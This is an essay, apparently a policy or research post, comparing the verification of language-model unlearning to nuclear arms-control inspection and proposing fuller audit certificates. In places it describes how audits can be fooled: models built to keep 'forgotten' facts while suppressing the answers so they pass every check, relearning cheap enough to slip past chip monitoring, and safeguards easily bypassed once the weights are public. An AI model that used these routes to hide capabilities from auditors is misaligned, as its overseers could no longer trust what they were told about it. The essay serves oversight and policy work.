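Missiles are few, expensive and visible, and take years to replace, whereas a new way to reach knowledge left in a model may take only a new wording. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts, made the models unlearn them, and trained reference models that had never seen those facts. By a common standard, unlearning succeeds if the model matches the reference on the wordings used in training. When tested on new wordings, models that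 met this standard still assigned the unlearned facts about 17 times the probability expected of a model that had never learned them (converted from the paper's logarithmic scale).

Destroying missiles achieves little when bombers can carry the spare warheads. The same is nearly always true of blocking access to knowledge that a model still holds, because there are more routes to it than anyone can close. Closing one only delays access until someone finds another.

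That time is more useful when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer can then watch for new attacks and block them, and many casual users will give up after a few attempts. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer watch for attacks or block them, and Hickey points out that anyone with the weights can easily bypass the safeguards.

The ease of copying a model is a bigger difference from the nuclear case. If each weight takes one byte, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, the size of Kimi K3, fits on a 3-terabyte hard drive. Nuclear accounting works because material is conserved, so a missing kilogram of plutonium shows up as a shortage somewhere. Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors can't detect a stolen or hidden copy by looking for a shortage. Hatz also reports, from earlier work, that nothing in the nuclear field directly resembles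 the public release of trained weights.

Copying does help an auditor, who can make a hundred copies of a model, attack each in a different way and still have the original. Inspectors could not experiment freely on a warhead. The auditor can also check that two copies are identical by comparing digital fingerprints of the files, which is much easier than comparing two warheads.

### The auditor has no satellites

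American and Soviet inspectors never had to rely on the host alone, because their governments had satellites, radars and spies. Independent intelligence also mattered to the IAEA. According to Baker, it has investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in four countries. It investigated those in Syria, North Korea and Iran mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies, and those in Iraq under special powers granted after the war.

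An AI auditor usually has no such source. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear monitoring rests on physical measurements that independent experts can check, whereas methods for examining a network's internals do not yet give conclusive evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that even inside a data centre, inspectors would find no physical traces that distinguish a permitted computation from a forbidden one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), verifying a property of every use of a model would probably require extensive access and tight security to ensure that no use goes unrecorded.

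Monitoring AI chips would not fill this gap, because relearning takes too little computation to be detected. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. The relearning test in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens on models with 6.9 billion weights, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10²² operations, about 800 times as many. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could finish the whole test in about seven hours at half its rated speed.

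The auditor therefore depends on the developer to supply the right model, honest records and a complete list of copies. A developer may be able to cheat with little effort. Yang and Yeung built models that retained the facts they were supposed to have forgotten but always lowered the scores of the correct answers at the last step. In 12 of 45 trials, the model passed every check that ran it without further training.

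Whistleblowers and staff interviews, which Baker and colleagues propose for governments, could help an auditor too. Someone who knows about a hidden copy can report it, even though no test of the official model would reveal it. But how well this works depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

### Some capabilities have no separate store

Soviet crews could remove the warhead from an SS-20 because engineers had built it as a separate object. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many pieces of knowledge and are spread more widely through the weights.

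*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that standard unlearning methods also damage a model's ordinary scientific ability, because hazardous and ordinary science share vocabulary and reasoning. Most of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill survived the removal of security data, which may be another example of this overlap.

A certificate that such a capability has been removed may not refer to anything definite. An auditor can still report what skilled testers got the model to do. Hickey's preference for limiting weapons platforms also looks sensible here, because a rule about what a model may control does not require anyone to find the capability inside the model.

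### Two certificates for one model

Suppose a company has made Heron, a 7-billion-weight model, unlearn hazardous virology and now wants to release the weights. Before unlearning, Heron answered 71 percent of 1,000 multiple-choice questions correctly, where guessing gives 25 percent. Here are two accurate certificates an auditor might issue.

| | Narrow certificate | Full certificate |
|---|---|---|
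| Claim | Heron scores 26 percent on the virology test | The same score, for one file of weights identified by its fingerprint; the auditor does not certify removal |
| What remains in the model | Not stated | General biology, and the ability to use virology text supplied in a prompt |
| Relearning | Not stated | Heron reached 62 percent after 400 training steps on virology text; a control that had never seen such text needed 2,000 |
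| Auditor's access | Questions only, for three weeks | Weights, original model and training logs, for three months, on the developer's machines |
| Old copies and data | Not stated | The developer keeps one original model and the deleted text in a locked store; the auditor cannot rule out other copies |
| Re-inspection | Not stated | After any further training, a new link to outside documents, a new type of attack or any opening of the store; otherwise after 12 months |

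A reader of the narrow certificate would probably conclude that Heron's virology knowledge had been removed. The full certificate shows a recovered share of 80 percent and a relearning cost ratio of 0.2, which means that much of the knowledge is still in the model. Anyone who downloaded Heron and found suitable text could repeat those 400 steps. A government would have good reason to object to the release, even though both certificates show the same test score.

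The relearning entry is the hardest to fill in because it needs a control, which is expensive to train. A fixed pass mark, which developers might prefer, can reject even models that never saw the forgotten facts. When Yang and Yeung used fixed limits on damage to other knowledge and on recovery after relearning, such reference models passed in only 1 of 45 trials. When they based the limits on the reference models' results instead, their method certified a model in 15 trials and declined to in the other 30. An auditor who cannot afford a control should state this on the certificate and must be free to answer "uncertified".

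Yang and Yeung also set an example by stating their method's limits. They say it compares a given set of candidate models, offers no privacy guarantee, and assumes that nobody designed a candidate to beat it. The last assumption would be a serious gap in a certificate for a developer with money at stake.

The entry on access tells the reader how far to trust the others. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies:

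| Level | Typical audit | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of questions to the model, plus some internal information | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Months, with partial access to the system, internal documents and staff | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, with full access to the models | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
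| 4 | Continuous checks, including hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They call the highest level "treaty-grade", and in January 2026 they judged it infeasible. They roughly estimate that an audit at level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that the top two levels would cost several million dollars a year. Heron's narrow certificate would fall at or below level 1. Its full certificate would be closer to level 2 plus access to the weights, and could still miss a hidden copy.

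Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For unlearning, further training is the obvious trigger, since training on even ordinary Wikipedia articles can undo some safeguards. This works only while the developer has control of the model. If Heron's weights are public, people can keep using the copies they downloaded after the certificate expires. Daley makes the same point about forbidden training runs, arguing that if one is discovered after someone has copied the model, we learn that it happened but too late for a warning.

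### Is a narrow certificate worth having?

Critics of narrow certificates can cite the IAEA's early experience. Baker writes that a handful of countries ran secret weapons programmes while under inspections designed for declared sites, and that this gap in coverage seems to have encouraged them. A developer who knows which questions an auditor will ask has a similar incentive to fix only those answers. The certificate would then reward developers for suppressing knowledge and make really removing it seem unnecessary.

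The history also supports starting small, since every one of the strongest systems Baker studied grew out of a weaker one. IAEA inspections at first covered only research reactors, and the two superpowers accepted inspectors at their intermediate-range missile bases before extending the practice to long-range missiles. Brundage and colleagues consider even a level 1 audit better than leaving a company to assess itself. Some people also need only a limited guarantee. Someone who wants a home address removed from a company's chatbot may be satisfied if the chatbot stops giving it, as long as the company does not share the weights.

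Deciding how much evidence is enough is a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and no experiment can settle it. In 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. A regulator choosing between 400 and 10,000 steps of relearning will be making the same kind of judgement.

What readers already know probably matters more than how much the certificate covers. An INF inspection report could safely be narrow because both governments had negotiated the treaty, knew that the warheads would survive, and had their own intelligence about the other side. A hospital or a court that receives a certificate on a model has none of that background. A certificate based only on test questions is too weak to justify releasing weights for anyone to download when the knowledge in question is hazardous.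 It can be useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers, as long as its limits appear next to its claim. Heron's narrow certificate would need only two more sentences, stating that nobody had tested relearning and that the developer still had the original model.
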